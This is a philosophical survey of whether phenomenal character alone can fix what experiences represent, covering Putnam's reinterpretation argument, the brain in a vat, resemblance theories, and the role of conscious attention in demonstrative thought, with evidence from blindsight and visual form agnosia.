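Every expression now refers to something different, but no sentence has changed its truth value. "The ball is yellow" was true because "yellow" applied to the ball. It is still true, because "the ball" now refers to the lemon, and "yellow" now applies to the lemon and the plate. "The lemon is round" was false and is still false, because "the lemon" now refers to the plate, and "round" no longer applies to the plate. "Something is yellow and round" was true because of the ball and is now true because of the lemon.

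This works for any number of things. Let π(x) be the thing that replaces x, and let π(S) be the set of things that replace the members of a set S. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a predicate that applied to the members of S now applies to the members of π(S). Since x is in S if and only if π(x) is in π(S), every simple sentence keeps its truth value. So does every sentence built from simple ones with words such as "not", "and" and "every". The same method works for a relation such as "next to" if we replace both members of each pair.

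So even a complete list of the true sentences would not reveal what the words refer to. Putnam also argued that it becomes too easy for beliefs to be true. Suppose someone is right about the ball but wrongly believes that the lemon is round and not yellow, and that the plate is yellow and not round. If her word for the lemon refers to the plate, and her word for the plate to the lemon, all her beliefs are true. In general, any consistent theory is true under some interpretation, provided the world contains the right number of things. Unless something rules out such interpretations, a theory that passed every test people could set would have to be true.

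An obvious reply is that "yellow" refers to yellow things because they cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that one can reinterpret the words "cause" and "refer" along with the rest. David Lewis objected in 1984 that a causal theorist thinks causation itself connects words with things, whatever the word "causation" refers to. Lewis also thought that some groups of things are more natural than others, and that words tend to refer to the natural ones. The yellow things would then be a better candidate for what "yellow" refers to than the lemon and the plate. A causal theorist can therefore resist Putnam's argument, but someone who thinks that phenomenal character alone fixes content cannot use causation to do so.

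### Adding to the film

Mendelovici compares experience to a film that plays in a person's mind. The film contains a yellow ball on a lawn, or at least what Papineau calls a quasi-object. She thinks that nothing in the film settles how the world has to be for the film to be correct. Adding an arrow that points from the ball to the world outside, or a voice that explains what the ball stands for, would not help, she argues, because each would be "just more movie".

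The same problem affects Horgan and Tienson's argument about the phenomenal duplicates who seem to see a crooked picture. If Mendelovici is right, the experience of checking the picture with a level is just another experience, and it cannot determine what the world would have to be like for the earlier one to be accurate.

An experience as of something round seems to suit a ball better than a lemon, whereas the word "round" could easily have meant something else. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can use this apparent difference between experiences and words, but she has to explain what it means for an experience to suit a ball.

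### Whether the brain in the vat is mistaken

Mendelovici concludes that an experience is true if the world *conforms* to the appearance. She imagines a brain in a vat that worries about being a brain in a vat. States of the computer reliably cause its experiences, so on a simple causal theory most of them are true. She thinks this would not comfort the brain, because it wants to know whether the world is as it appears to be. If so, reliable causes are not enough to give an experience the truth conditions that matter to its subject. She adds that they are not necessary either, because the swamp person, who has no history, could also wonder whether the world is as it appears to be.

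Papineau also has the intuition that the brain is mistaken, but he cannot find a clear meaning for "conform". If it means "resemble", he does not see how things beyond the mind could resemble elements of experience, unless idealism is true and there is nothing beyond the mind. He thinks tracking is the only kind of representation, and that tracking theorists have various ways to explain why the brain seems mistaken. For example, if someone moved a person's brain to a vat last night, its states would keep their functions, so a teleosemantic theory could imply that the brain is wrong when it seems to see a yellow ball.

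Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had *always* been in a vat would mostly have true beliefs. He compared the brain to an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never had anything to do with him. Likewise, no tree has ever played a part in how the brain uses the word "tree", so the word does not refer to trees. If it refers to anything, it refers to the states of the computer that cause the brain to use it. When the brain thinks that there is a tree ahead, those states usually occur, so its thought is usually true. Its thought that it is not a brain in a vat is also true, because its word "vat" refers to certain states of the computer, and the brain is not inside those states.

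Chalmers reached a similar conclusion in an essay on the film *The Matrix* and later in his book *Reality+* (2022). He treats the story of the vat as a hypothesis about what physical things are made of. When physicists discovered that balls consist of particles that behave very strangely, nobody concluded that there are no balls. The brain should not conclude that there are no balls either if it discovers that the balls it knows consist of bits in a computer. The bits affect one another in the patterns that the brain attributes to balls and lawns, and Chalmers thinks this is enough for balls and lawns to exist in the brain's world. The brain might still have some false beliefs, for example that nothing exists outside the space it seems to live in.

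Mendelovici could accept much of this as an account of the brain's *words* and still ask about its experiences. No state of the computer is yellow in the simple way that the ball looks yellow. But Chalmers thinks that nothing on a real lawn is yellow in that way either, so the brain's experience of color is no less accurate than anyone else's. The disagreement is clearer for shape. The computer can supply something that plays the causal role of a round thing, but probably nothing that is actually round. So the brain is right about shape if its experience requires only that causal role, and probably wrong if it requires actual roundness. A defender of phenomenal intentionality who thinks the brain is wrong has to explain how an appearance could require roundness and not merely something with the right effects.

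### Purporting to refer

Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* (2003), gives character a smaller task. He imagines an isolated brain that is an exact physical duplicate of his own. It seems to him that its experiences and thoughts would represent things to it in the same manner as his do to him. But he also accepts that what a thought refers to depends on causal and social links. The two claims seem to conflict, and he sets out the argument against the isolated brain as follows:

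1. The content of a thought is intentional.
2. A thought can be intentional only if it, or some concept it relies on, actually refers to something.
3. For thoughts about the outside world, reference depends on external links.
4. So an isolated brain could not share the content of Loar's thoughts about the outside world.

Loar rejects the second step. In his view, intentionality consists in *purporting* to refer, which is part of what it is like to have the experience or thought. When someone hallucinates a frightening animal and thinks "that horrifying animal", her thought is directed at an animal as definitely as if one were there. Loar says he cannot even conceive of his visual experience without this directedness.

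Loar's opponents reply that a thought must purport to refer to something *of some kind*. "The oldest dolphin in Andorra" probably refers to nothing, but it is clear what it purports to refer to, because "dolphin" refers to dolphins. They say that if none of the isolated brain's concepts referred to anything, its thoughts would not purport to be about anything in particular. Loar has to say that a concept can purport to pick out a property without the help of any concept that actually picks one out.

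He could have avoided this by holding that a few basic concepts refer without external links. For example, anything that people used in reasoning the way they use "and" would mean "and". Putnam's reinterpretation also does not change the meaning of such logical words. Loar describes, but does not endorse, a theory that treats spatial concepts the same way, so that even an isolated brain could think about one thing being between two others. Putnam called theories of this sort magical because they imply that the mind can grasp properties outside it without any natural connection to them.

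Loar's account explains why it seems to the brain in the vat that it is in touch with a ball, but not why the brain would be mistaken. Its experience purports to refer, just as a person's does, but the environment determines what, if anything, it refers to. If it refers to a state of the computer, the experience may well be accurate, and if it refers to nothing, it has no truth conditions and so cannot be false. Loar differs from Papineau mainly in counting the apparent directedness as intentionality, and this does not explain how an appearance could set a condition on the world.

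### Experiences with the right structure

To explain apparent directedness, Farkas, whose observations about after-images Papineau uses, and Farid Masrour both argued in 2013 that experiences seem to be of outside things because of how their parts are related. Kenneally (2018) describes their examples in *Intentionality from Structure*. When someone walks towards a fire, its brightness, warmth, crackle and smell become stronger together. When she walks towards a tree, it fills more of her visual field as it seems to get nearer. An after-image does not fit such patterns. For example, it takes a moment to come back after she blinks.

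Farkas also imagines someone who feels pain only when her skin touches a certain patch of a leaf. Pain usually seems to be a sensation in the body, but Farkas thinks this person would come to experience the pain as a feature of the leaf. The sensation could be the same as an ordinary pain and differ only in how it relates to her other experiences. Kenneally extends the idea from perception to phenomenal intentionality in general and compares the parts of an experience to paints, which are not about anything in the tube but can make up a picture of a battle on a canvas.

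In *A Structuralist Theory of Phenomenal Intentionality*, White (2023) claims that an experience has content only if it presents itself as an experience of something distinct from itself. A creature that experienced only unchanging red everywhere, or only a chaotic swarm of colours, would have no basis for distinguishing its experience from anything else. In human experience, neighbouring elements are usually alike, the boundaries between groups are smooth, and what people see tends to agree with what they hear and touch. White thinks this regular structure makes an experience seem to come from stable things outside it, even to someone who is convinced that she is hallucinating.

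Besides these patterns, White includes the way people group the parts of what they see. If a patch of colour shrinks, for example, a person may see an object of constant size moving away. Grouping can also affect how bright something looks. In the Kanizsa triangle, three dark discs with wedges missing make people see a triangle that is not there, and the triangle looks brighter than the identical background around it.

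Mendelovici objects that White needs a reason to think some experiences have content and others do not. She thinks that even the experience of uniform red could represent a simple red quality that objects might have. White replies that representing red differs from merely having a red experience, because a person represents red only if the red appears to belong to something independent of the experience. This seems a reasonable requirement for experiences about the external world, though Mendelovici uses "content" for anything a person has before the mind.

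Philip Woodward raises a more serious difficulty by asking why a given pattern should present one thing and not another. White offers a partial answer from evolution. Sudden changes in the light that reaches the eye often come from the edges of objects, and finding edges is useful, so visual systems evolved to turn such changes into experiences as of edges. This explains how people came to have experiences with this structure, but not why the structure presents an *edge*. White thinks no defender of phenomenal intentionality could explain that, because any explanation would have to appeal to something besides phenomenal character, which would then determine the content. So he accepts as a brute fact that experiences with this character represent edges.

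Structure alone would not answer Putnam either. His reinterpretation changes what every word refers to but preserves all the relations among the things the words apply to. If an experience required only that the world contain things related in a certain pattern, it would not matter what those things were like in themselves. The brain in the vat has experiences with the same structure as a person's. They seem to come from something stable outside them, and they do, because the computer produces them. White can count the brain as mistaken only by relying on the specific contents that he leaves unexplained.

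### Resemblance

Ott thinks structure can explain why an experience seems to be about something outside the mind, but not why it is about a cube in particular. To explain that, he turns to resemblance, which he thinks is the only internal relation left. When Jane stands in front of a black cube on a white floor, her experience is "cube-ish", and the colour in it has a shape that resembles the cube's. He knows that few philosophers like resemblance theories, and he invites those who reject resemblance to reject phenomenal intentionality too.

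Some of the usual objections rely on cases of resemblance without representation. Two cars resemble each other, but neither represents the other. Jane's experience and the cube also resemble each other, but the cube does not represent anything. Ott can easily reply that only experiences with a suitable structure are representations, and that resemblance merely determines what they represent.

Satosi Watanabe raised a stranger problem, which he called the ugly duckling theorem. He argued that any two things are as similar as any other two if one counts every predicate that applies to both. In the world of the ball, the lemon and the plate, a predicate could apply to any of eight groups, including the empty group. Two of these groups contain both the ball and the lemon, one with only them and one with all three things. The same is true of every other pair, so the lemon is no more like the ball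 than like the plate. By the same reasoning, Jane's cube-ish experience would be no more like a cube than like a sphere.

Ott replies that resemblance depends on real properties, not on every predicate someone could define. He adds that shared properties matter more if people notice them, as they notice shape. Like Lewis in his reply to Putnam, he treats some groups of things as more natural than others. This seems right, since sharing a shape is surely different from belonging to the same arbitrary list.

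Error is harder to explain if representing something requires resembling it. Ott answers that an experience can resemble a thing in some respects and not in others. If Jane feels the wrong shape under her hand, her experience may still match the boulder in its distance from her and its contact with her hand. If she seems to see a pink elephant when only the boulder is there, nothing in her experience matches the boulder, and she is not misrepresenting the boulder or anything else. Apparent size is also hard to explain, because a hawk takes up more of Jane's visual field as it flies closer but does not seem to grow. Ott thinks she usually experiences the hawk's constant size, and experiences the changing size only when she attends to it, perhaps to draw the hawk.

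George Berkeley had raised a more basic objection in his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), where he claimed that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". He used this likeness principle against philosophers such as Descartes and Locke, who held that ideas represent material objects. Berkeley agreed that an idea would have to resemble an object to represent it, but he asked how a colour could be like something invisible, or hardness like something that nobody can touch. If an idea can resemble only another idea, it cannot represent a material object.

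Scholars disagree about why Berkeley accepted this principle. *A Conceptual Interpretation of Berkeley's Likeness Principle* (2021) traces it to the account of resemblance in his works on vision and to his belief that ideas are transparent. *Resemblance, Representation and Scepticism* treats it as a premise in an argument that matter cannot have anything like the properties people perceive. On either reading, the principle threatens Ott's proposal, although Ott does not mention Berkeley.

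Ott can answer that an experience and a cube can have the same shape in different ways. A cube has its shape by filling a region of space, which he agrees no experience does. He borrows Descartes's term "objective being" for the way a shape exists in experience, and he admits that much about it is obscure. This obscurity is a serious problem. If saying that a shape exists in an experience just means that the experience represents the shape, resemblance does not explain representation. If it means that part of the experience literally has the shape, the proposal conflicts with Ott's concession that no experience fills a region of space, and it faces Papineau's doubts about whether experiences have spatial properties at all.

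Ott mentions a way to avoid this choice. Perhaps experiences and objects resemble each other only in their internal relations, as a map resembles a country. Berkeley's objection is then much weaker, because the same pattern of relations can hold among ideas and among physical things. But many things resemble each other in this way. The computer's states vary along with the experiences of the brain in the vat, so they could match those experiences too. If this kind of resemblance is enough, the brain may not be mistaken.

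If experiences have shapes in Ott's stronger sense, however, the brain's experience is round in the relevant way and nothing in the computer is. This gives "conform" the clear sense that Papineau could not find, because the brain's surroundings do not resemble its experience. Even so, Ott's treatment of the pink elephant suggests that the brain is not misrepresenting the computer. Its experience would match a lawn with a ball, but no such lawn is nearby.

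Michelle Montague uses resemblance differently. In *Perception*, a blog post about her book *The Given*, she distinguishes the redness of an experience from the redness that a person attributes to a ball. On her account, the person attributes the second redness because the first resembles it. The account does not require the ball itself to resemble the experience, so it allows for error more easily. But it connects the experience only with a property that the person takes the ball to have. Montague treats what that property is, and whether colour experiences can be accurate, as further questions.

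### Starting from one's own experiences

Mendelovici suggests a way to set conditions on the external world without a prior link to outside things. Perhaps people can refer directly to their own present experiences, to the contents of those experiences and to the similarities and differences among them. If so, they might use these to specify how the world would have to be. She presents this only as a possibility.

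The argument starts from Loar's plausible claim that people have concepts they apply directly to their own sensations. *Introduction to Consciousness and Content*, written for a collection of Loar's essays, gives the example of someone who sips red wine and notices that it is tangy and then sour. Explaining how her thought refers to the sourness does not seem to require a causal theory. If the sensation itself fixes the thought's reference, it is also hard to see how Putnam could reinterpret the thought.

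The difficulty is explaining how appearance could set conditions on an external object, such as a ball. Papineau supposes that a person would have to say that her experience is true if the world contains a power to cause experiences like it. She could not refer to whatever does cause them, because the reference would then depend on her environment. Papineau thinks the appeal to powers is a tolerable account of colour, since being yellow may well be a power to look a certain way to people. It is a strange account of shape, because a ball seems to be round in itself, whatever experiences it could produce. It also wrongly implies that the brain in the vat has true experiences, since the computer has the power to cause experiences as of a yellow ball, although Mendelovici introduced the brain as an example of someone who is mistaken.

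Mendelovici could rely on similarities instead of powers. A person might notice that two parts of her experience are alike and a third is different, and require that the world contain things related in the same way. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1927 that people know the outside world only through structure of this kind. The mathematician Max Newman replied the next year that people would then know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains, because any collection of the right size can be arranged into any pattern. Putnam later made a similar point about theories, and the computer would again meet the condition.

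To exclude the computer, she would have to require that outside things be *similar* to one another in the same sense that the parts of her experience are, not just that some relation among them have the same pattern. States of a computer might fail to meet this stronger condition. But she knows this kind of similarity only from comparing experiences, and Berkeley would ask whether it makes sense to suppose that it also holds between things nobody experiences.

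## Conscious attention and reference to particular things

Even if an appearance could determine what a thing must be like to match it, it would not determine which thing an experience is about. If a woman sees one yellow ball on the lawn today and an indistinguishable one in its place tomorrow, her two experiences can have the same phenomenal character. Yet if she thinks "that ball is hollow" each time, one thought may be true and the other false, because they are about different balls. Philosophers call this the problem of particularity.

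In *Singular Experiences (With and Without Objects)*, Mendelovici (2021) asks whether experiences have singular contents, which involve a particular thing and not only properties that other things could share. Someone who looks at her dog Lily seems to be aware of one particular animal, and it seems wrong to say that she represents only some features Lily happens to have. Seeing Lily also lets her think about Lily, which is easier to explain if her experience is already about that dog. But her experience could have the same character if she were looking at Lily's exact double or hallucinating.

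In his seminars at Princeton, Frank Jackson used to hold up two quarters, name each one and hide them behind his back. He then showed the audience one of them and asked which it was. Nobody could tell, and Jackson concluded that people identify particular things only by their properties. But the demonstration tests whether people can recognise a coin when they see it again. Someone who cannot say which of the named coins he is looking at can still think "that coin is shiny" about the one in Jackson's hand.

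### What picks out the ball

A causal theorist can say that the woman's thought is about whichever ball produced her experience. *The Role of Experience in Demonstrative Thought* (Barkasi, 2019) describes a version in which the mind opens a temporary file for information about a thing it perceives, and the file is about the main source of that information. The woman's file today is about one ball and her file tomorrow is about the other, even though both files contain the same information.

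In *Reference and Attention*, Kelly (2004) uses an example based on H. P. Grice's causal theory of perception. It looks to someone as if there is a coffee mug in front of him, and there is one, but mirrors have been arranged so that the light reaching his eyes comes from an identical mug behind him. On Grice's theory, he sees the mug behind him. He cannot discover this by looking, however carefully he attends.

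Naive realists hold that the woman has two different experiences, even though she cannot tell them apart, because each includes a different ball. This explains why seeing a ball lets her think about that particular ball. However, hallucination remains a difficulty for this view, and Mendelovici finds it mysterious how anything outside a person could enter that person's consciousness.

Others hold that experiences have only general content, such as that there is a yellow ball at a certain distance straight ahead. This explains why the two experiences on the lawn are alike. But it also implies that in the mirror example, the hidden mug in front of the perceiver makes his experience accurate, even if he is seeing a different mug. John Searle avoided this by including the causal link in the content, so that the experience is accurate only if the mug ahead is causing that very experience.

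Mendelovici proposes that experiences have two kinds of content. An experience of Lily has a singular *phenomenal* content, which presents something as one unrepeatable thing with various properties. This content would be the same if Tily were there, or no dog at all. The owner is also disposed to accept that this content stands for something more, such as the dog causing her present experience. Mendelovici thinks that accepting this is enough to make it stand for that dog, at least for the owner. Similarly, someone can make a pen stand for the tallest person on Earth by deciding that it does, without knowing who that is. So the experience represents Lily herself, but only derivatively.

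This account explains why the owner cannot tell Lily from Tily and yet takes her experience to be about Lily. But if a description selects the dog, the account conflicts with an influential view of the thoughts people express with "that". Smithies (2011), in *What Is the Role of Consciousness in Demonstrative Thought?*, illustrates the view with someone who is blindfolded among white mugs, points at random and says "That mug is white". She thinks of the mug only as the one she is pointing at. If she takes off the blindfold and looks at it, she can think about it in a way that depends on her seeing it, which philosophers call demonstrative thought.

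Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that no description can replace a demonstrative thought such as "that ball". A person can have this thought without having the concepts of perception or of herself, which she would need to think "the ball I am now seeing". Nor can she always use a description of the ball's location. If a bottle of pills spills on a table, she may be able to specify the exact place of one pill only as the place where *that pill* is. She is thinking about that particular pill because her gaze is fixed on it, not because she has the idea of fixing her gaze on something.

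Mendelovici allows that a causal theory of reference could replace the description. That would avoid Evans's objection, but the causal link would then make Lily the referent, and the phenomenal content would explain only why the experience seems to be of one particular thing.

### From acquaintance to conscious attention

Evans's point about the pill leaves open whether the perceiver has to be conscious of it. Bertrand Russell had made consciousness essential. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he held that all knowledge rests on acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a thing, without inference or description. But he thought that people were acquainted only with the sense-data that balls produce in them, not with the balls themselves.

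*Acquaintance, Conceptual Capacities, and Attention* (2019) highlights the controversial part of Russell's idea, that acquaintance is a source of knowledge independent of conceptual thought. Wilfrid Sellars and John McDowell called this a myth because they thought perception could provide knowledge only if it already involved concepts.

In *Reference and Consciousness*, Campbell (2002) defends a descendant of Russell's view, in which conscious attention acquaints people with ordinary objects. He asks the reader to imagine a crowded dinner table at which someone makes a remark about "that woman". The listener sees many faces and has not yet singled out the woman, but he can reliably guess what she is eating and wearing, and can point to her when asked. Campbell thinks that, in an ordinary sense, the listener does not know who the speaker means until he consciously singles her out.

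Campbell supports this judgement with an argument:

1. Knowing what "that" refers to is what causes and justifies a person's ways of checking claims about the thing and acting on them.
2. Conscious attention to the thing is what causes and justifies these ways of checking and acting.
3. So conscious attention to the thing provides the knowledge of what "that" refers to.

Campbell relies on vision research to explain the second step. Suppose someone has to say whether a small x lies inside a loop drawn on a page. According to Shimon Ullman, the visual system solves this by "colouring in" outwards from the x. If the colouring meets a boundary on all sides, the x is inside. The process is unconscious, but it needs a starting point, and Campbell thinks that conscious attention to the x provides one.

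Kelly calls this a "targets" view and contrasts it with two others. On one, a fielder catches a ball because he consciously experiences its distance, direction and speed, and uses this information to move his hands. On the other, experience makes no difference to what he does. Campbell thinks that experience selects the ball, and that unconscious processes then mostly guide the fielder's movements.

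Attention also has to bring together the properties of a single object. Anne Treisman found that when people are distracted, they sometimes report a red T after seeing a green T and a red O. She concluded that attention to a location joins the colour and shape there. Campbell builds on her theory to explain how someone who attends to a ball can move from "that is yellow" and "that is round" to "that is yellow and round".

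None of this explains why the attention must be *conscious*. Campbell answers that people think of a ball as the thing that has and explains its tendencies to roll, bounce and fit in the hand, not just as a set of those tendencies. He argues that only experience can provide this conception, because experience is a relation to the ball itself. Someone who could successfully reach for unseen objects would know that her reaching worked but not why.

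### Whether something else could select the object

Smithies agrees with Campbell that demonstrative thought requires conscious attention but does not think Campbell has explained why. He uses the super-blindsighter, an imaginary person Ned Block introduced in 1995. People with blindsight deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but can guess correctly what is there when prompted. The super-blindsighter needs no prompting, and in Smithies's version he confidently forms true beliefs about things he does not consciously see. He could not be so reliable unless something selected the right objects for his visual system to process. If something outside consciousness can do this, experience is not needed to select targets.

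The appeal to the ball itself does not clearly help either. Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that early vision contains a few indexes, each of which locks onto an object and follows it without representing its location or any other property. If he is even possibly right, Smithies argues, an unconscious process could also relate a person to the object itself. The most damaging objection uses Campbell's own example of the woman at the dinner table. She is already somewhere in the listener's experience, and his visual system is already selecting information about her. Both of Campbell's conditions for explaining demonstrative thought therefore seem to be met, yet the listener still does not know which woman the speaker means.

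Smithies therefore gives consciousness a different role:

1. Someone can think of an object demonstratively only if she has information about it that immediately justifies beliefs about it.
2. Information about an object immediately justifies beliefs about it only if she consciously experiences the object.
3. So she can think of an object demonstratively only if she consciously experiences it.

"Immediately" means without relying on other beliefs, such as the belief that her eyes are reliable. Smithies supports the second premise by comparing the super-blindsighter with Laurence BonJour's character Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think that he is one. When Norman comes to believe that the President is in a certain city, he has nothing to distinguish this belief from a guess. Smithies thinks both men's beliefs are unjustified, however confident they feel. He adds that a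 person needs attention to *use* the justification her experience provides, which is why the listener has to single the woman out.

This argument explains the dinner-table example better than Campbell's does, but it assumes that justification depends only on what is accessible from a person's own point of view. Philosophers who think a reliable process can justify beliefs by itself will say Norman and the super-blindsighter are justified. They can then accept that thinking "that ball" requires justification but deny that it requires experience.

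Kelly doubts that conscious attention is necessary. He imagines a man with blindsight who, after years of feedback from his nurses, trusts his guesses as other people trust their eyes. Kelly is inclined to think that this man sometimes knows which object he is detecting. Smithies could reply that the man now relies on a belief about his own reliability, and so thinks of the object by description, as whatever is causing his guesses. This seems hard to settle without first deciding what counts as a demonstrative thought.

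Kelly also argues that conscious attention is not sufficient for referring to a particular thing. In an example from Evans, two identical steel balls hang from one point on the ceiling and whirl around each other too fast to follow. Someone can stare at both and still be unable to think about one rather than the other. Patients with Bálint's syndrome, which results from damage to both parietal lobes, see only one object at a time. Kelly describes research in which a patient looked at a red X and a blue O for up to 10 seconds and was as likely to see a blue X or a red O as one of the real letters. If the patient attends to a blue X, there may be no fact about which of the two letters he is attending to.

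These cases suggest that attention has to stay on one object and group its properties roughly correctly. The mirror example, which Kelly uses for the same purpose, is less convincing. The man cannot tell whether the mug he sees is in front of him or behind him, but people can apparently think "that mug" even when they are wrong about where it is.

Barkasi's more modest account is that experience makes visual information available for directing attention voluntarily. He asks readers to look at the centre of an array of dots and shift their attention to another dot. This is easy when the dot is near the centre and hard when it is far out, where experience is less detailed. Studies of monkeys fit this pattern. The part of the frontal eye fields that controls short shifts receives signals from the brain areas most closely associated with conscious vision, but researchers have found no such connections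 to the part that controls long shifts. Barkasi admits that this shows only that experience probably guides attention, since those brain areas could guide it without the experience they produce.

Barkasi thinks that other kinds of access to visual information might guide attention too. Nobody knew that blindsighted people could guess so well until experimenters made them guess, so perhaps experimenters could also get them to try shifting their attention to an object in the blind area, such as the highest one. No one has yet run this experiment, but if their responses to that object became faster or more accurate, something other than experience would be guiding their attention.

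Another difficulty is that the brain selects a great deal before a person is aware of anything. In a review of *Reference and Consciousness*, Brinck gives the example of someone crossing her bedroom with only one task in mind, answering the phone. Her visual system still picks out the things on the floor and the corner of the bed, and ignores the colour of the sheets. Brinck also doubts that attention starts from bare locations, as Treisman's theory suggests, because the visual system has to divide the scene into regions before it can locate anything. She still agrees that understanding the word "that" requires conscious attention.

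### What people can do without reporting that they see

Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues introduced blindsight in the 1970s through their work with a patient known as D.B. Surgery had removed part of D.B.'s right occipital lobe, including primary visual cortex, and he said he could see nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. The experimenters flashed lights there and asked him to guess where they had been by pointing or moving his eyes. They also asked him to guess the orientation of lines and whether a shape was an X or an O. He located the lights with what Weiskrantz called "striking" accuracy and did well above chance on the orientation of lines. According to the 1974 report, which Smithies quotes, D.B. was surprised by his results and insisted that he had been "guessing".

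Critics suggested that light from the flashes had scattered onto the part of the retina that served D.B.'s good visual field. Weiskrantz answered by projecting lights onto the optic disc, which has no receptors. D.B. could not detect them, though stray light from there should have helped him just as much. This is good evidence that he was processing the stimuli in his blind field, but the claim that he was unaware of them depends on his reports.

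G.Y. lost most of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain in a childhood accident. In 1999, Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz tested whether he could attend to places in his blind field. He had to respond to a target after a cue indicated where it was likely to appear. He responded better when the cue was correct, whether the cue was an arrow in his good field or was itself in the blind field. A blind-field cue could also direct his attention to a location other than its own. The researchers concluded that attention and awareness are not the same process.

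The result is a problem for anyone who defines attention as a form of consciousness. But as Smithies points out in *Attention is Rational-Access Consciousness*, the relation between attention and consciousness depends on whether one defines attention by what it does or by what it is like. G.Y. attended in the sense that his brain gave priority to some information. He was attending to a *place*, before the appearance of a target he would not report seeing, which is not yet singling out an object and thinking "that one". He also sometimes had a non-visual feeling that something had happened, although the cues that directed his attention elsewhere worked without it.

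In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey introduced another test, in which G.Y. decided whether a stimulus had appeared in his blind field and then bet a small or a large amount on his answer. He was right on about 70% of trials but placed the large bet on only about 48% of his correct answers. The researchers inferred that he did not know when he was right. Yet at even odds, someone who is right 70% of the time wins an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of his stake, so he should bet the large amount every time, even if he cannot tell which answers are correct. G.Y. may therefore have bet small because he underestimated his overall accuracy or disliked losing money, and his bets do not directly show what he experienced on each trial.

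D.F. has a different condition, visual form agnosia. Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged her brain and left her unable to see shapes or the orientation of lines. As Kelly describes, she nevertheless opens her hand to the right width when she reaches for a mug. In 1991, Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and their colleagues tested her with a card and a slotted disc that they could rotate. Her answers varied widely when they asked her to turn the card to match the slot without reaching towards it, but when she was asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly, starting early in the movement.

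Goodale and Milner concluded that separate pathways in the brain serve conscious vision and the control of action, but the separation may be less complete. In 2012, Thomas Schenk reported that D.F. no longer adjusted her grip to an object's size when she could not feel the object at the end of her reach. Members of the original team replied that her grip still followed visible size when every object she touched felt equally wide. In any case, D.F. can see colours and textures, so she can be conscious of the disc without seeing how its slot is oriented. Her case shows that an unreported property can guide action, but it does not show that a person can have a demonstrative thought about an unseen object.

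### Whether the vision is weakly conscious

Someone may say "I saw nothing" because she had no experience, or because her experience was so faint that she was unwilling to report it. Signal detection theory, as used in a debate between Phillips and Block, explains why these two cases are hard to tell apart. On this theory, a person answers "yes" only when her sensory response passes some criterion, which may be strict or lenient.

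Suppose a person's sensory response averages 0 when there is no light and 1 when there is a faint one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If she says "yes" only when her response exceeds a criterion of 2, she will say it on about 16% of the trials with a light. Now suppose she is told that the light appeared in one of two intervals and has to choose which. If she chooses the interval with the stronger response, she will be right about 76% of the time (the standard normal probability of a value below 1/√2). She denies seeing most of the lights but still guesses well, even though her sensory response to the light is the same in both tasks.

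Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that researchers should assume that all perception is conscious unless evidence forces them to think otherwise. He regards blindsight as degraded conscious vision that patients are reluctant to report. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) found support for this view in a patient known as G.R. She showed the usual signs of blindsight when tested with the usual methods, but when she rated the clarity of her experience on a graded scale, her results suggested weak conscious vision. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, a review from March 2026, blindsight seems to disappear when researchers use such scales, though this does not rule out unconscious perception.

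In 2015, Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau looked for unconscious perception in healthy people. Participants saw two brief displays masked by other images, and judged the tilt of a pattern in each, although only one display actually contained a pattern. They then bet on the judgement they were more confident about. If people could perceive a pattern unconsciously, they should have judged the tilt of some patterns better than chance while their bets remained at chance, but Peters and Lau found no such patterns. This counts against many earlier experiments with masked images, but does not show that the same is true of people with brain damage. The conclusion also depends on confidence going with experience, and someone could in principle be confident about a judgement without any experience of the pattern.

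For patients, some evidence points the other way. Researchers can use the hits and false alarms in a yes-or-no task to calculate a person's sensitivity separately from her criterion. When Paul Azzopardi and Cowey did this for G.Y. in 1997, his forced choices were better than his yes-or-no answers predicted, whereas the two matched in people with normal sight. A strict criterion would not produce this difference, but a criterion that shifted from trial to trial might.

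Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. They think Phillips can explain certain studies individually but has more trouble explaining several key findings together. They also argue that a criterion could affect perception itself, not only what people are willing to say. On their view, blindsight is remarkable because awareness can be much worse than the patient's sensitivity would suggest, even if it is not zero. Brogaard (2010), in *Are there unconscious perceptual processes?*, had gone further and defended the traditional view that blindsight and the vision that guides D.F.'s hand are both unconscious.

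Patient data fit this relative claim better than either extreme. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, a study from December 2025, included eight people with cerebral blindness. All of them sometimes reported seeing or sensing something in the blind field. Four did so on more than 10% of trials, and one of those four was confident about a stimulus's colour but not its shape. The other four did so on fewer than 10%, and some of their reports came after they had moved their eyes to look straight at the stimulus. The researchers chose the 10% boundary, so it does not separate patients with experience from patients without any.

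In animal experiments, researchers can control the brain damage. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, a mouse study from April 2026, found that removing primary visual cortex led to blindsight-like behaviour only if a connected part of the thalamus was also damaged. Suppressing the hippocampus had a similar effect. These results may help identify which brain areas conscious vision needs, but mice cannot report what they see, and the researchers call the vision only "putatively" conscious.

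### What awareness adds to guidance

An object can guide a person's hand, her guesses or the priority her brain gives to a place without her reporting that she sees it. Whether the states responsible for this represent anything is a further question. Patients with blindsight cannot notice an object for themselves and wonder what it is. D.B. answered because someone had told him there was a shape and had given him two options, so he could think of the X as the shape he was being asked about. D.F. can do more, since she can see the disc by its colour and decide to post a card into it. This fits Campbell's idea that conscious vision selects a target and unconscious processes then control the movement.

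This does not show that consciousness is *necessary* for such selection. As Barkasi notes, people with blindsight lack both experience of the object and ready access to the information, and either loss could explain why they do not think "that one". Only someone like the super-blindsighter would have the access without the experience, and he is imaginary. If the sceptics are right, the evidence for necessity is weaker still, because D.B. had a faint experience of the X. His difficulty would then show that a faint experience is not enough for demonstrative thought, not that such thought requires experience.

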